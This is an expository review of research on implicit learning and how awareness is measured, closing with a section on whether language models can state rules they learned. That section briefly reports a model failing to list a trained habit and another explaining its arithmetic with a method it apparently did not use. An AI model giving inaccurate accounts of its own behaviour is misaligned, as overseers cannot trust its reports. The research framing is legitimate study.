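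No-loss gambling provides the best evidence here that the guessing criterion detects more than caution. Students bet on the card for only 28% of the strings, but they judged 58% of those strings correctly. A student who was aware of a useful hunch would have had good reason to bet on it. Some may have preferred the card for other reasons, such as a mistaken idea about luck, so the method doesn't completely rule out conscious hunches. Accuracy on these strings was also modest compared with the 75% students scored when they bet on their own judgment.

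### Separating self-knowledge from caution

Another approach is to measure how well people's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones, regardless of how readily they report being confident in general. Researchers call this metacognitive sensitivity. A common measure, type II d′, applies signal detection analysis to the confidence ratings, counting a confident correct answer as a hit and a confident wrong answer as a false alarm.

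In the first table, the participant was confident on 45 of her 69 correct answers (65.2%) and 15 of her 31 wrong ones (48.4%). The function z converts each proportion into a position on a normal curve:

Type II d′ = z(0.652) − z(0.484) = 0.39 − (−0.04) = 0.43

A score of zero would mean that her confidence was unrelated to her accuracy. Someone who claimed to be sure of every answer would also show no metacognitive sensitivity.

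In practice, the measure isn't completely free of bias. If the same participant reported her weak hunches, as in the second table, her score would rise to 0.65, although she knew no more than before. One team of researchers found that type II d′ varies with people's general level of confidence. Dienes and Seth found no significant relationship of this kind, but in their data type II d′ correlated .94 with the simple difference in accuracy between confident and unconfident answers, so calculating it added little information.

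It is also hard to compare people's confidence ratings when their accuracy differs, because a person who is right only 55% of the time has few successes beyond luck for her confidence to pick out. To account for this, Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau calculated how sensitive an ideal judge, whose confidence used all the evidence behind the answers, would have to be to produce the same pattern of confidence. Dividing this figure by the person's actual sensitivity on the task gives her metacognitive efficiency. If her sensitivity is 1.0 but her confidence ratings match those of an ideal judge with a sensitivity of 0.6, her efficiency is 0.6.

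This helps distinguish someone who has learned little but is aware of it from someone who has learned a lot without realizing it. But low efficiency can also come from careless ratings, and high efficiency applies only to judgment knowledge. The speaker who rejects "a red big ball" could score close to 1 without being able to explain why the phrase is wrong. Betting well doesn't prove consciousness either. Dienes and Seth point out that simple machine-learning programs can learn to bet well on their own answers, and they don't conclude that the programs are conscious.

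### What researchers agree on

Objective and subjective measures of awareness can conflict even within one experiment. Zou and Luo (2025), in *Implicit learning of unfamiliar tone sandhi patterns in lexical recognition*, had 27 Mandarin speakers from Beijing learn phrases in an artificial language while concentrating on word order. The phrases also followed unfamiliar rules from a neighboring dialect about how one syllable's tone changes before another. Participants could later tell correct tones from incorrect ones in phrases they had learned. Their confidence ratings suggested they were unaware of the pattern, but their reaction times suggested they had noticed it.

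In *Studying unconscious processing* (2025), Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues tried to find common ground on such problems. The 32 researchers included Dienes and Shanks, who have long disagreed about implicit learning. They held three meetings and kept only recommendations that at least two-thirds of the group supported, though not every author endorses all of them.

Unlike most of the experiments described so far, Stockart and colleagues' work concerns stimuli that people don't consciously see, such as a digit that flashes up too briefly to notice. In a grammar experiment, people see every letter and may be unaware only of what they have learned. Stockart and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of unconscious processing, but say that much of their discussion of objective and subjective measures still applies.

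One recommendation is to use both performance tests and learners' own reports, preferably on every trial, and to base the performance test on the same feature that is supposed to influence behavior. Researchers should also collect enough answers on the awareness test to detect weak knowledge. In 12 studies that one team reanalyzed, an average of 335 trials were used to measure the unconscious effect, but only 82 were used for the performance test of awareness. It is also recommended to check whether selecting unaware participants or trials after the data are collected has distorted the results.

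For the subjective measure, 78% of the group preferred a four-point scale on which people rate how clearly they saw something, from no experience to a clear one. Some members objected strongly, partly because cautious people will still choose lower ratings. The scale would also be hard to use for a grammar, since a learner can't have a "brief glimpse" of a rule in the same sense.

The group did not agree on whether to ask for the judgment or the subjective report first, or whether researchers need to show complete unawareness. They also found no definitive way to interpret results when people beat chance but report no awareness. These people may have used unconscious knowledge, or they may have been too cautious about reporting awareness. Stockart and colleagues advise researchers to state which measure a claim rests on and how the conclusion would change if that measure were biased.

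In *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, the philosopher Phillips welcomes most of this advice but expects it to produce little agreement. Even if every laboratory followed it, people with blindsight would still perform well while reporting that they see nothing. Some researchers would call this unconscious perception, while others would call it weak conscious experience that the patients are too cautious to report. Phillips says researchers also disagree more deeply about whether a person can have a conscious experience that she cannot use in reasoning or report. Both sides can explain any test result, so he thinks researchers need to examine what they mean by consciousness as well as improve their methods.

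Research on grammar learning can avoid some of this dispute, because whether a learner knows that she knows is a narrower question than whether she has an experience. But part of Phillips's objection still applies. A student might bet on the shuffled card and yet be right about the string 58% of the time. Everyone could accept that she has some useful knowledge and doesn't trust it. Her knowledge is unconscious if conscious knowledge means knowing that one knows, but conscious if it is enough that she can use it to answer a direct question. More bets from her won't decide between these definitions.

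## How much apparent unawareness is measurement error?

Nobody can put a single figure on measurement error, but it could account for most of the apparent unawareness in contextual cuing, where researchers have studied the problem most closely. They have often given short awareness tests to small groups, which makes awareness easy to miss. But finding that learners were aware doesn't show that their awareness caused the learning.

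### Weak tests of awareness

In contextual cuing, a visual search task, people look for a sideways T among Ls and press a key to show which way it points. Half of the displays repeat many times, always with the T in the same place, while the rest are new each time. People gradually become faster with the repeated displays than with the new ones, although nobody has told them that any repeat. Afterward, they typically see old and new displays and say which they recognize. If they do no better than chance, researchers usually call the learning implicit.

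*Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2015) reviewed 73 studies of this task, with 181 statistical analyses of awareness tests. Of these analyses, 78.5% found no significant awareness. But 21.5% did, and if nobody had been aware, chance would have produced no more than about 5%. People also scored above chance on the awareness tests, significantly or not, in about two-thirds of the experiments.

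Half of the tests had 16 participants or fewer, which is too few to detect much. Across the 96 analyses that reported enough detail, awareness scores averaged 0.31 standard deviations above chance (pooled d = 0.31). An experiment with 16 people has about a 21% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and 84 people are needed for an 80% chance. Vadillo and his coauthors then removed every result that was significant by itself. The remaining experiments had each reported no awareness, but together they showed a small effect (d = 0.16, 95% interval 0.10 to 0.22).

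Selective publication is unlikely to explain the pooled evidence of awareness. If journals had favored chance findings of awareness, significant results should have been most common in the weakest tests, but they were more common in tests with more trials. The pooled effects may still be somewhat too high, because studies that found no awareness were less likely to report the numbers needed for pooling.

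Later experiments show the same contrast between small and larger samples. In *Contextual Cueing Effect Under Rapid Presentation*, 15 people called 53% of the repeated displays old and 48% of the new ones. The difference was not significant, and the paper treats this as a lack of explicit memory, though it notes that 24 trials may be too few. *The effect of task-irrelevant objects in spatial contextual cueing* pools data from 50 people across several experiments. They called 48.3% of the repeated displays old and 40.2% of the new ones, a significant difference.

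### Could so little awareness explain the learning?

Awareness could still explain the effect on search times, even though the measured awareness effect is only 0.31 and the search effect is usually larger than one standard deviation. Researchers measure search times over hundreds of trials but recognition over a few dozen, and people seem to learn only a few of the displays. Suppose a participant recognizes 2 of the 12 repeated displays and guesses on the rest. On average, she will call 7 of the 12 repeated displays old (58%) and 6 of the 12 new ones (50%). Luck in her guesses can easily hide this difference, although she is fully aware of the two displays she learned.

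Meyen, Vadillo and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for contextual cueing beyond explicit recognition*, make the related point that the same information can produce a clear average difference between groups and poor guesses about individuals. Their example is the weights of newborn babies. Boys and girls differ by about 100 grams on average, which is easy to confirm by weighing enough babies. But the standard deviation within each sex is about 400 grams, so someone guessing a baby's sex from its weight will be right only about 55% of the time.

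Meyen and his coauthors therefore put search times and recognition on the same scale. They estimated how well someone could tell repeated displays from new ones using only the search times, and compared this with how well people recognized the repeated displays. Reingold and Merikle had recommended a version of this comparison between direct and indirect tests. Across 56 experiments and conditions from 20 studies, search times were clearly more informative than recognition in only four, all from one study. In those four, people were faster with the "repeated" displays from the first block, before any display had repeated.

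These results remove a common argument for unconscious learning, but they don't show that awareness caused the learning. Vadillo and colleagues conclude that the learning was conscious, but a pooled score can't establish that. An average of 0.16 could come from a minority who recognized a few displays while everyone else guessed, and the guessers might have become faster too. Even people who recognized a display may have noticed it only after they got faster at it, and some may have passed the test on a feeling of familiarity alone. Search times are also noisy, because of eye and hand movements, so people may have learned more than those times show.

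### Selecting the people who seem unaware

When a group shows some awareness, researchers often look at only the participants who scored at or below chance on the awareness test. If these participants also learned, their learning seems to have been unconscious. Willingham and colleagues used this approach in their 1989 sequence experiment, selecting people by what they reported. In *Regressive research*, Shanks (2016) argues that this approach misleads because of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores on one measure to be less extreme on another.

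A person's score on an awareness test is partly luck:

Observed score = true score + error

To predict true scores from observed ones, we need to know how much the true score changes, on average, for each point of observed score. If the error is unrelated to the true score, this slope is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores. That ratio is the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that is not measurement error. So:

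Expected true score = group mean + reliability × (observed score − group mean)

Suppose mean awareness is 0.5, where zero means no awareness, and the measure's reliability is 0.4. Someone who scores zero has an expected true score of 0.5 + 0.4 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.3. People who appear completely unaware therefore have, on average, 60% of the group's mean awareness.

| Observed score | Expected true score |
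|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.1 |

A group selected for scoring zero or less will average somewhat below 0.3, since some members scored below zero. But its true awareness will be higher than its scores, because people who had bad luck on the test were more likely to be selected.

People classed as unaware can easily show learning without having any unconscious knowledge. Shanks simulated 200 participants whose search times and awareness scores both depended on a single memory strength, each with its own random error. The average speedup was about 100 milliseconds, and people with awareness scores of zero or less still sped up by 64 milliseconds. This simulation exaggerates the problem, because the awareness score is almost all noise, with a reliability of only about 0.08. But Shanks found the same pattern in another simulation with a reliability of 0.76. That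 simulation was modeled on an experiment reported as evidence of unconscious subtraction, and in both, some people who scored above chance were counted as unaware.

Real data also show regression to the mean. In an earlier experiment by Smyth and Shanks, 40 people learned repeated displays and then guessed which quarter of the screen should contain a missing T. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Shanks divided the test into two halves and found that 14 people had scored at or below chance in the first half. Their scores rose by an average of 8 percentage points in the second half. Practice can't fully explain this, because people who scored low in the second half had scored 10 points higher in the first.

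The test's two halves correlated only 0.37, which is an estimate of its reliability. Other awareness tests also have low reliability. *Progressing, not regressing* reports that only 4 of 18 experiments on unconscious processing had awareness measures with a reliability of at least 0.7.

Even with regression to the mean, some people may be truly unaware. The formula for the expected true score assumes that awareness varies smoothly from person to person. If instead half of the people have a true score of zero and the other half have a true score of 1, the mean is still 0.5 and the reliability can still be 0.4. In that case, if the errors follow a normal distribution, about 79% of the people who score exactly zero will be truly unaware. Researchers may not be able to tell from the scores alone which kind of group they have.

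Shanks accepts that results consistent with regression don't rule out unconscious learning. In the experiment with the missing T, the 14 low scorers had an average speedup of 116 milliseconds, compared with 81 for the whole group. Regression alone predicts a speedup slightly below the whole group's average. With only 14 people, the difference could easily be chance, but a real unconscious effect can't be ruled out.

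### Two measures of the same memory

Noise can also make two measures of one memory appear to reflect different kinds of knowledge. Shanks and Perruchet trained 148 people on the serial reaction time task across two experiments. In the test, people responded to short sequences, then rated each one from 1 (certainly new) to 6 (certainly old). They responded faster to old sequences than to new ones with the same rating. In one experiment, this was true even among sequences rated 1.

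This looks like strong evidence for unconscious knowledge, because people who can't tell two sequences apart by memory still respond to them differently. But Shanks and Perruchet reproduced it with a model that has only one memory strength, f, which they call familiarity. It averages 0.6 for old sequences and 0.4 for new ones, and determines both measures:

Response time = 200 + 100(1 − f) + 300e₁

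Rating = 1 + 2f + 3e₂, rounded to the nearest whole number

The errors e₁ and e₂ are separate random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose an old sequence has a familiarity of 0.6 and a new one has 0.4. If e₂ is 0.27 for the old sequence and 0.40 for the new one, the person will rate both sequences 3. The new sequence gets the same rating only because its e₂ is larger, but e₂ has no effect on response time. If e₁ is 0.5 for both, the person will respond in 390 milliseconds to the old sequence and 410 to the new one.

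Without the errors, sequences with the same familiarity would get the same rating and response time in the model, and the dissociation would disappear. The model shows that researchers should expect this dissociation from any two imperfectly correlated measures, even if both depend on the same memory, but it doesn't show that people have only one kind of knowledge.

Low correlations raise the same problem. Researchers have argued that if people who learn more don't score higher on awareness tests, the learning must be independent of awareness. But unreliable measures can't correlate strongly with anything:

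Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

If two measures depend on exactly the same knowledge but each has a reliability of .4, they will correlate at only .4. Small samples make such a correlation hard to detect. Meyen and colleagues describe a study of 16 people in which a correlation of .29 was taken to mean there was no relationship, although its 95% interval ran from −.24 to .69.

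The best reply to this argument comes from Ben Colagiuri and Evan Livesey, who tested 766 people and found a correlation of only .03 between contextual cuing and recognition. With a sample that large, the correlation is unlikely to exceed about .10. Unreliability alone could reduce a perfect correlation to .10 if both measures had reliabilities of about .10, which would be very low even for this field.

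Meyen and colleagues suggest other reasons for the low correlation. Colagiuri and Livesey averaged search times over the whole experiment, so people who learned at different speeds could have different averages even if they ended up knowing the same amount. Search times may also stop improving while recognition continues to improve. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has shown that they account for the result. When Meyen and colleagues compared the two measures for each person, search times were significantly more informative than recognition for 6.3% of people, close to the 5% expected by chance. But comparisons for single participants are noisy and would miss many modest differences.

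### How can researchers deal with the error?

The simplest remedy is a longer awareness test. In Smyth and Shanks's work, a test detected significant awareness with 96 trials but not with 24. By a standard formula, a test with a reliability of 0.37 would need about four times as many trials to reach 0.7. A longer test also comes closer to meeting the sensitivity criterion, since it can detect weaker conscious knowledge. But a long test gives people more time to forget what they learned and more chances to become familiar with the displays.

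Researchers can also measure the error and allow for it. Shanks recommends using two independent awareness scores, which can come from the odd and even trials of one test. One score selects the people who seem unaware, and the other estimates how aware they are. If only one score is available, researchers can calculate how much learning regression to the mean alone would predict in the selected group, and check whether the group learned more than that.

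Asking about awareness on every trial doesn't avoid measurement error, because people can make mistakes in these reports too. *Predictions from masked motion with and without obstacles* defends separate awareness tests partly because researchers can estimate how reliable those tests are.

Bayesian tests can provide evidence that awareness is absent, which a nonsignificant result cannot. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. Vadillo and colleagues calculated Bayes factors for the 96 awareness results, and most favored no awareness, but never by as much as ten to one. They used standard settings, which assume that if people were aware, the effect had an even chance of being larger than about 0.7. A true effect of 0.16 fits that assumption poorly, so the test can favor no awareness even when people have a little. Researchers can test for smaller effects and keep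 collecting data until the evidence is strong either way.

*Increasing power for detecting awareness* (Lublinsky, Yaron and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether every participant is at chance, instead of whether the group average is. The paper concerns studies of hidden images, using awareness tests with two possible answers. If nobody is aware, each person's number of correct answers should vary like the number of heads in a series of coin flips, so researchers know how much variation to expect without estimating it from the participants.

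One part of the test checks whether the average score is higher than guessing would produce, and the other checks whether individual scores vary more than guessing would produce. Suppose one person gets 70 of 100 answers right and another gets 30. Their average is 50%, so the first part detects nothing. The second part does, because two people who were guessing would score this far from 50% only about once in nine million times. The person who scored 30% may have seen the images and confused the two keys.

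In simulations where a quarter of the participants were slightly aware, the new combined test outperformed the usual ones. Lublinsky and colleagues also reanalyzed 79 results from 15 studies. The new and standard tests agreed on 61. In six others, only the new test and its Bayesian version found awareness, while in three others they missed awareness that two standard tests detected. In some simulations where a quarter of the participants were aware, the Bayesian version produced substantial evidence in more than 20% of samples that nobody was aware.

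The test is useful for checking the claim that a whole group was unaware. But a few aware people can be enough to reject that claim, and the result doesn't show whether the others learned without awareness. Groups in learning experiments often show some awareness, so a more sensitive test will mostly confirm that some awareness was present.

Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer (2024), in *Functional dissociations versus post-hoc selection*, argue that researchers should stop looking for people or trials with zero awareness. They point out that correcting for regression to the mean moves awareness scores away from zero, so the correction will often remove the result that researchers wanted to explain. They recommend varying an experiment's conditions step by step and comparing how awareness and performance respond.

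The most convincing result would be a double dissociation, in which the same change improves performance but reduces awareness. Researchers have found this in masked priming, where a briefly flashed shape (the prime) affects how fast people respond to a later shape, and a mask makes the prime hard to see. Under some conditions, a longer delay between the prime and the mask strengthens the prime's effect on responses but makes people worse at identifying it.

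If task performance and measured awareness change in opposite directions, a single underlying quantity can't explain the result, by the logic of state-trace analysis. Random error could weaken both trends, but it would not make one rise and the other fall. The argument therefore doesn't require a perfectly reliable awareness test or participants who score zero on it.

A change that affects only one measure is weaker evidence. For example, the second task that reduced people's knowledge of the cards in the weather task may also have harmed their predictions by too little to detect. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that double dissociations can be hard to find, and their examples come from perception, not learning. Meyen and colleagues report that nobody has yet found convincing evidence of a double dissociation in contextual cuing.

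## Is there a separate unconscious learning system?

People probably learn in more than one way, using different parts of the brain. It is less clear that one of these ways forms a single system, or that a lack of awareness distinguishes it from the others. The strongest evidence for separate systems comes from patients with brain damage, but some of the tasks they do well on require less memory than researchers first thought.

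### Why the number of systems is a different question

A learner with only one learning system could still be unaware of some of what she knows. For example, the system might store everything in the same way, but she might be able to report only the stronger memories.

People could also have two learning systems and be conscious of what they learn with both. Shanks and St. John hold a view like this. They found no good evidence of unconscious learning, but they distinguish slow, effortful testing of hypotheses from quick memorization of examples and fragments. McLaren, Forrest and colleagues (2014), in *Associations and Propositions*, also argue for two ways of learning, but reject awareness as the way to tell them apart. In their account, people form simple associations between events and also reason with beliefs they can state.

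Ashby and Ell suggest three criteria for calling two processes separate systems. The processes should lead to different predictions about behavior, work in psychologically different ways, and depend on different brain structures or pathways. They consider the last the "gold standard". Evidence from rats comes close to meeting it. Damage to the tail of the caudate nucleus impairs rats' learning of visual discriminations but not of places, while damage to a pathway leading out of the hippocampus does the reverse. This is good evidence that rats have two systems, but it doesn't show what rats are conscious of.

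### Grammar learning in amnesia

People with amnesia have great difficulty remembering new facts and events. If they can still learn a grammar normally, this learning presumably doesn't depend on the kind of memory they have lost. Knowlton, Ramus and Squire (1992), in *Intact Artificial Grammar Learning in Amnesia*, found that 13 patients were as accurate as 14 healthy people at judging whether new strings followed the grammar, but were worse at recognizing the strings they had studied.

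People rely heavily on fragments, so memory for whole strings may be the wrong thing to test. Knowlton and Squire (1996) therefore also tested recognition of two- and three-letter fragments in *Artificial Grammar Learning Depends on Implicit Acquisition*. Eleven patients and 18 healthy people judged strings. At least five months later, nine of the patients studied strings again and took the fragment test, along with 12 other healthy people.

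| | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Legal strings accepted | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| Illegal strings accepted | 43.8% | 41.5% |
| Correct answers on the fragment test | 57.7% | 67.4% |

The patients were significantly worse at recognizing fragments, but they judged strings about as well as everyone else. Knowlton and Squire concluded that people can judge strings without conscious memory for fragments. In a further experiment, the patients could also judge strings written in new letters.

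The contrast is weaker than it first appears, because the patients scored about the same on both tasks, with about 59% of their judgments and 58% of the fragments correct. The experiment was also small, so it could have missed a real impairment in the patients' judgments. A rough calculation from the published statistics gives a 95% interval for the true gap in judgments that runs from about six points in the patients' favor to nine points in the healthy group's favor.

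*Is implicit learning spared in amnesia?* reports an impairment in patients with amnesia, using a grammar that separates knowledge of the rules from familiarity with letter pairs. Neither the patients nor healthy people learned the rules. Both groups tended to accept strings made of familiar pairs, but the patients did so significantly less.

Shanks and St. John also object that researchers had not directly examined whether patients were aware of what they were learning at the time. In Knowlton and Squire's first experiment, patients correctly reproduced 86% of the study strings on their first attempt. They may have noticed some of the letter pairs and forgotten them by the test. In that case, their judgments would rely on knowledge they had learned consciously but could no longer consciously remember.

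### Dot patterns and a blurred memory

In 1993 Knowlton and Squire reported a similar contrast with patterns of nine dots. *Investigating the Relationship Between Perceptual Categorization and Recognition Memory* (Palmeri and Flanery, 1999) describes the procedure. People saw 40 distorted versions of one unseen prototype, then decided whether new patterns belonged to the same category. In a separate task, they saw five random patterns eight times each and had to tell them from five new ones. Patients with amnesia had no significant difficulty categorizing patterns but did worse than healthy people at recognizing the ones they had seen.

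Robert Nosofsky and Safa Zaki showed in 1998 that a model with one memory can produce this result. The model stores every pattern a person studies and judges a test pattern by its total similarity to the stored ones:

Similarity = e^(−c × distance)

The number c is high if the person remembers patterns distinctly and low if her memories blur together. Nosofsky and Zaki assumed that patients differ from healthy people only in having a lower c.

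A simplified example shows why this affects the two tasks differently. Suppose unrelated patterns are 4 units apart, while a new member of the category is 3 units from each studied member. The total similarities are:

- Old pattern in the recognition task: 1 + 4e^(−4c)
- New pattern in the recognition task: 5e^(−4c)
- Category member: 40e^(−3c)
- Random pattern in the category task: 40e^(−4c)

The 1 in the first line is there because an old pattern matches its own memory exactly. Suppose also that the person says "yes" with probability S/(S + k), where S is the total similarity and k is a cutoff that makes her equally accurate on both kinds of pattern in a task. Her scores will be:

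| | Distinct memories (c = 1) | Blurred memories (c = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 77% | 63% |
| Categorization | 62% | 57% |

Blurring lowers her recognition score by 14 points but her categorization score by only five, and a small study could easily miss a five-point difference. Nosofsky and Zaki also reproduced the patients' results in healthy people by making them wait before the test, which presumably blurred their memories.

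A patient known as E.P. is harder to explain this way. In 1995 Squire and Knowlton reported that E.P. categorized 61.1% of the dot patterns correctly but recognized old patterns no better than chance. In the example, recognition falls to chance only when c is zero, and then categorization falls to chance too.

### Categorizing without any training

Palmeri and Flanery suspected that E.P. didn't need to remember the study patterns. The category test included the prototype four times, 20 slight distortions of it, 20 larger distortions and 40 random patterns. About half of the test patterns resembled one another, so a person could notice the resemblance during the test and guess that those patterns were the category members.

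*Learning About Categories in the Absence of Training* tested this with students who did a word-identification task and were then told that dot patterns had flashed on the screen too quickly to see. There had been no patterns, so the students were necessarily at chance when asked to recognize "old" ones. But they categorized 60.4% correctly, about the same as E.P. and the patients in the 1993 study, who scored 59.9%.

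In a second experiment, with 88 students and a new set of patterns for each person, those who had actually studied patterns did not categorize significantly better than those who hadn't. Flanery, who knew how the categories worked, also took the test ten times with new patterns, without studying any members, and got 81.3% right.

Knowlton and Squire had tried something similar in 1993, and their untrained group scored at chance. But they had asked that group to imagine having seen patterns, and its members tended to reject everything. Palmeri and Flanery suggest that these people doubted the task was possible, whereas E.P. and the students who believed the cover story had a reason to look for a category.

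This shows that E.P.'s score is no evidence of memory for the study patterns, though it doesn't prove that E.P. learned during the test. Palmeri and Mack (2015), in *How experimental trial context affects perceptual categorization*, add that amnesia spares working memory, which could be enough to compare a few recent test patterns. Palmeri and Flanery's remedy was to use distortions of a second prototype as the nonmembers. People would then see two clusters during the test, and without memory of the study phase they couldn't know which was the right one.

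Sučević, Schapiro and Zeithamova (2023) report in *A neural network model of hippocampal contributions to category learning* that patients do have trouble when they must learn two categories of dot patterns instead of one. They are also worse than healthy people at learning to sort paintings by artist. Across studies, they can learn some new categories, but not as well as healthy people.

### The reverse pattern in Parkinson's disease

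If amnesia merely weakens a single memory system, no group of patients should show the opposite problem. Studies using the weather prediction task seemed to find such a group. In *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia*, Knowlton, Squire and Gluck found that patients with amnesia improved from 50% to about 65% correct, at the same rate as healthy people. In *A Neostriatal Habit Learning System in Humans*, Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996) then compared patients with amnesia to patients with Parkinson's disease, which damages the neostriatum, a region deep in the brain.

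| | Learned to predict the weather? | Remembered the training session? |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | Yes | Poorly |
| Parkinson's disease | No | Yes |

Each group did better than the other on one of the measures, so a single memory system that is stronger in one group can't explain the results. Knowlton, Mangels and Squire concluded that the neostriatum supports the gradual learning of habits, separately from the regions damaged in amnesia.

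At least two things must differ between the groups, but they need not be conscious and unconscious learning. Price linked success on the weather task to awareness and hypothesis testing, and found that healthy older adults also had trouble with it. Patients with Parkinson's disease may therefore fail partly because they have trouble finding and testing strategies. Price also found that the patients, but not the healthy older adults, did poorly on an information-integration task, which seemed to rely on implicit processes. This is better evidence that the damaged region makes a separate contribution.

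The results from amnesia are also open to question. *Learning strategies in amnesia* reports that patients learned a classification task just as healthy people did, but also had good explicit knowledge of how it worked. If so, explaining their success doesn't require an unconscious system. Hopkins (2004) points out that brain scans had confirmed hippocampal damage in only three of the eight patients in the first weather study. Several of the others had damage elsewhere, so their success is weak evidence that people can learn the task without a hippocampus.

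The hippocampus may also do both jobs. Sučević and colleagues built a computer model of it with two pathways. One learns quickly and keeps similar items apart, and the other learns more slowly and picks up what items have in common. The model learned the weather task and two other category tasks. When the researchers disabled the first pathway, the model became worse at recognizing particular items but could still categorize. So, at least in a model, damage to part of one structure can produce the same contrast that suggested two brain systems.

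### A crossover that others could not repeat

In 1988 Neil Hayes and Donald Broadbent looked for two systems in healthy people, using the simulated-person task that Berry and Broadbent also used. Participants chose one of 12 attitudes, from very unfriendly (1) to loving (12), and tried to get a friendly reply. The immediate version followed this equation:

Reply = entry − 2 + r

Here r is −1, 0 or 1 at random. The delayed version used the previous entry instead:

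Reply = previous entry − 2 + r

Suppose a friendly reply is an 8 and r is always zero.

| Trial | Entry | Immediate version | Delayed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | Depends on an earlier entry |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

In the delayed version, the friendly reply appears just after the participant enters 5, but it is a response to the 10 she entered earlier. As in Berry and Broadbent's experiments, people could describe the immediate version much better than the delayed one. Hayes and Broadbent took this to mean that people had learned the immediate version consciously, using working memory, and the delayed version unconsciously, without it.

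They let people practice until the two groups were performing about equally well, then changed the −2 in the equations to +2. A participant who had been entering 10 to get an 8 now had to enter 6. The change disrupted the delayed group more when people did only this task, but it disrupted the immediate group more when they also had to call out random letters or digits.

The theory predicts this crossover if the second task occupies the conscious system and lets the unconscious one work without interference. Shanks and St. John accept that the crossover was a problem for the view that people have a single learning mechanism.

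But in 1993 Green and Shanks could not replicate it. In their experiments, the change disrupted both groups about equally, with or without the second task. They suggested that Hayes and Broadbent had included people who had learned very little before the change. Someone who never learned to enter 10 has nothing to unlearn, so a group with many such people would seem to cope well with the new rule. Shanks co-wrote both the replication attempt and the review that reports it, so another attempt by a team with no stake in the question would help.

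McLaren and colleagues cite a different crossover, which Perruchet discovered in experiments on blinking. A puff of air follows a tone on half of the trials, at random. After several puffs in a row, people expect another one less, as if a puff-free trial were due, but they become more likely to blink at the tone. Expectation and blinking move in opposite directions, so conscious expectation can't drive the blinks. However, a run of puffs might make people blink more readily for a while even if they learned nothing about the tone.

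### What would count against each position?

Arthur Reber and Shanks disagree about whether unconscious learning exists. Perruchet and Annie Vinter take a position between them. They argue that unconscious associative processes shape how people perceive and remember things, but that all the resulting knowledge is conscious. For example, a learner may not notice how XV became a familiar unit, but she consciously sees it as one. This fits Perruchet and Pacteau's finding that explicit knowledge of letter pairs seems sufficient for ordinary grammar judgments.

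Memory-systems researchers distinguish conscious memory for facts and events, which depends on the hippocampus and nearby areas, from learning that doesn't need those regions. Paul Reber, who is not the Reber of the grammar experiments, argues in *The neural basis of implicit learning and memory* (2013) that this second kind, implicit learning, comes from circuits throughout the brain adjusting with experience rather than from a single system.

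| Position | Main claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur Reber | People unconsciously learn the abstract structure of a grammar | They stop telling legal strings from illegal ones when fragments and other surface clues no longer help |
| Shanks | No convincing evidence shows learning without awareness | People repeatedly do better on an indirect test than on a closely matched direct one |
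| Perruchet and Vinter | Unconscious processes produce only conscious knowledge | People use a regularity that never affected anything they consciously perceived |
| Knowlton and Squire | People can learn grammars and categories without the memory lost in amnesia | Patients fail whenever they can't solve the task by learning during the test |
| Paul Reber | Implicit learning happens throughout the brain | Brain damage impairs every kind of implicit learning but leaves conscious memory intact |

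Arthur Reber's claim has fared worst, because experiments that control for surface clues have given it little support. Nobody has observed the kind of brain damage that would refute Paul Reber's theory, but the theory is also hard to test in other ways. Some patients with damage around the hippocampus do poorly on tasks that researchers consider implicit. Paul Reber allows for this by suggesting that implicit learning can also work on representations that the hippocampus helps to form. That may be true, but then neither success nor failure in these patients would count strongly against the theory.

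## Can language models state the rules they have learned?

Language models can sometimes state the rules they have learned. Models since GPT-4 can often state a simple rule when the prompt contains examples of it, and some have described habits they acquired in training. But one model followed a trained habit that it failed to list, and another explained its arithmetic with a method it didn't appear to use.

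A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text, much as the recurrent networks in the grammar research learned to predict the next letter. It can learn a rule during training, when examples change its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. It can also learn a rule from examples in its prompt, the text it is responding to, without any change to its weights.

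A model that learns from examples in a prompt can still see them when researchers ask for the rule, like a participant who is allowed to keep the study list. It can work out the rule at that point, even if it judged earlier items in some other way. A model that learned from the examples in training can't see them unless researchers show them again, so its position is closer to that of the people in Reber's experiments.

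### An artificial grammar in a prompt

Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, a grammar task that other researchers had designed for people. Each legal string had an illegal partner that differed by one letter, as with XXVJ and XXTJ. The models judged 120 strings in six blocks, with feedback after each string, while people had judged 480 strings in eight blocks.

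Both models became more accurate over the six blocks (the Bayes factor for improvement was far above 100). Like people, they did better on the simpler of two grammars. They then answered seven questions about the rules. Three were about which letters were likely to come first, second and last, one was about which letters could not appear twice in a row, and three were about what was likely to follow a particular letter or pair, such as X or XT. Their answers were also more accurate for the simpler grammar.

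The questions meet the information criterion fairly well, because they are about fragments and positions instead of abstract rules. Ma and Xu describe them as a test of implicit knowledge, but researchers who study people could just as well use them as an awareness test, because a participant who can say which letters come first has reported part of what she learned.

The questionnaire is weaker evidence about models than about people. The strings and feedback came earlier in the same conversation, so a model could answer by checking which letters had come first, even if it had not used that information to judge the strings. The results also don't show whether the runs with more accurate judgments had more accurate answers. We can't compare the models' scores directly with people's, because only people chose from a list of answers. And the task doesn't test unintentional learning, because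 the instructions told the models to use the feedback to improve.

Another of Ma and Xu's experiments gives a clearer sign of a gap. The models read 24 sentences of nonsense words in which "alt", for example, could come before "deech" but not "hift". GPT-4o then accepted about 60% of the legal test sentences and none of the illegal ones, not even those with the wrong pairing. But when the researchers asked why such sentences were wrong and how to fix them, it failed to identify which words belonged together.

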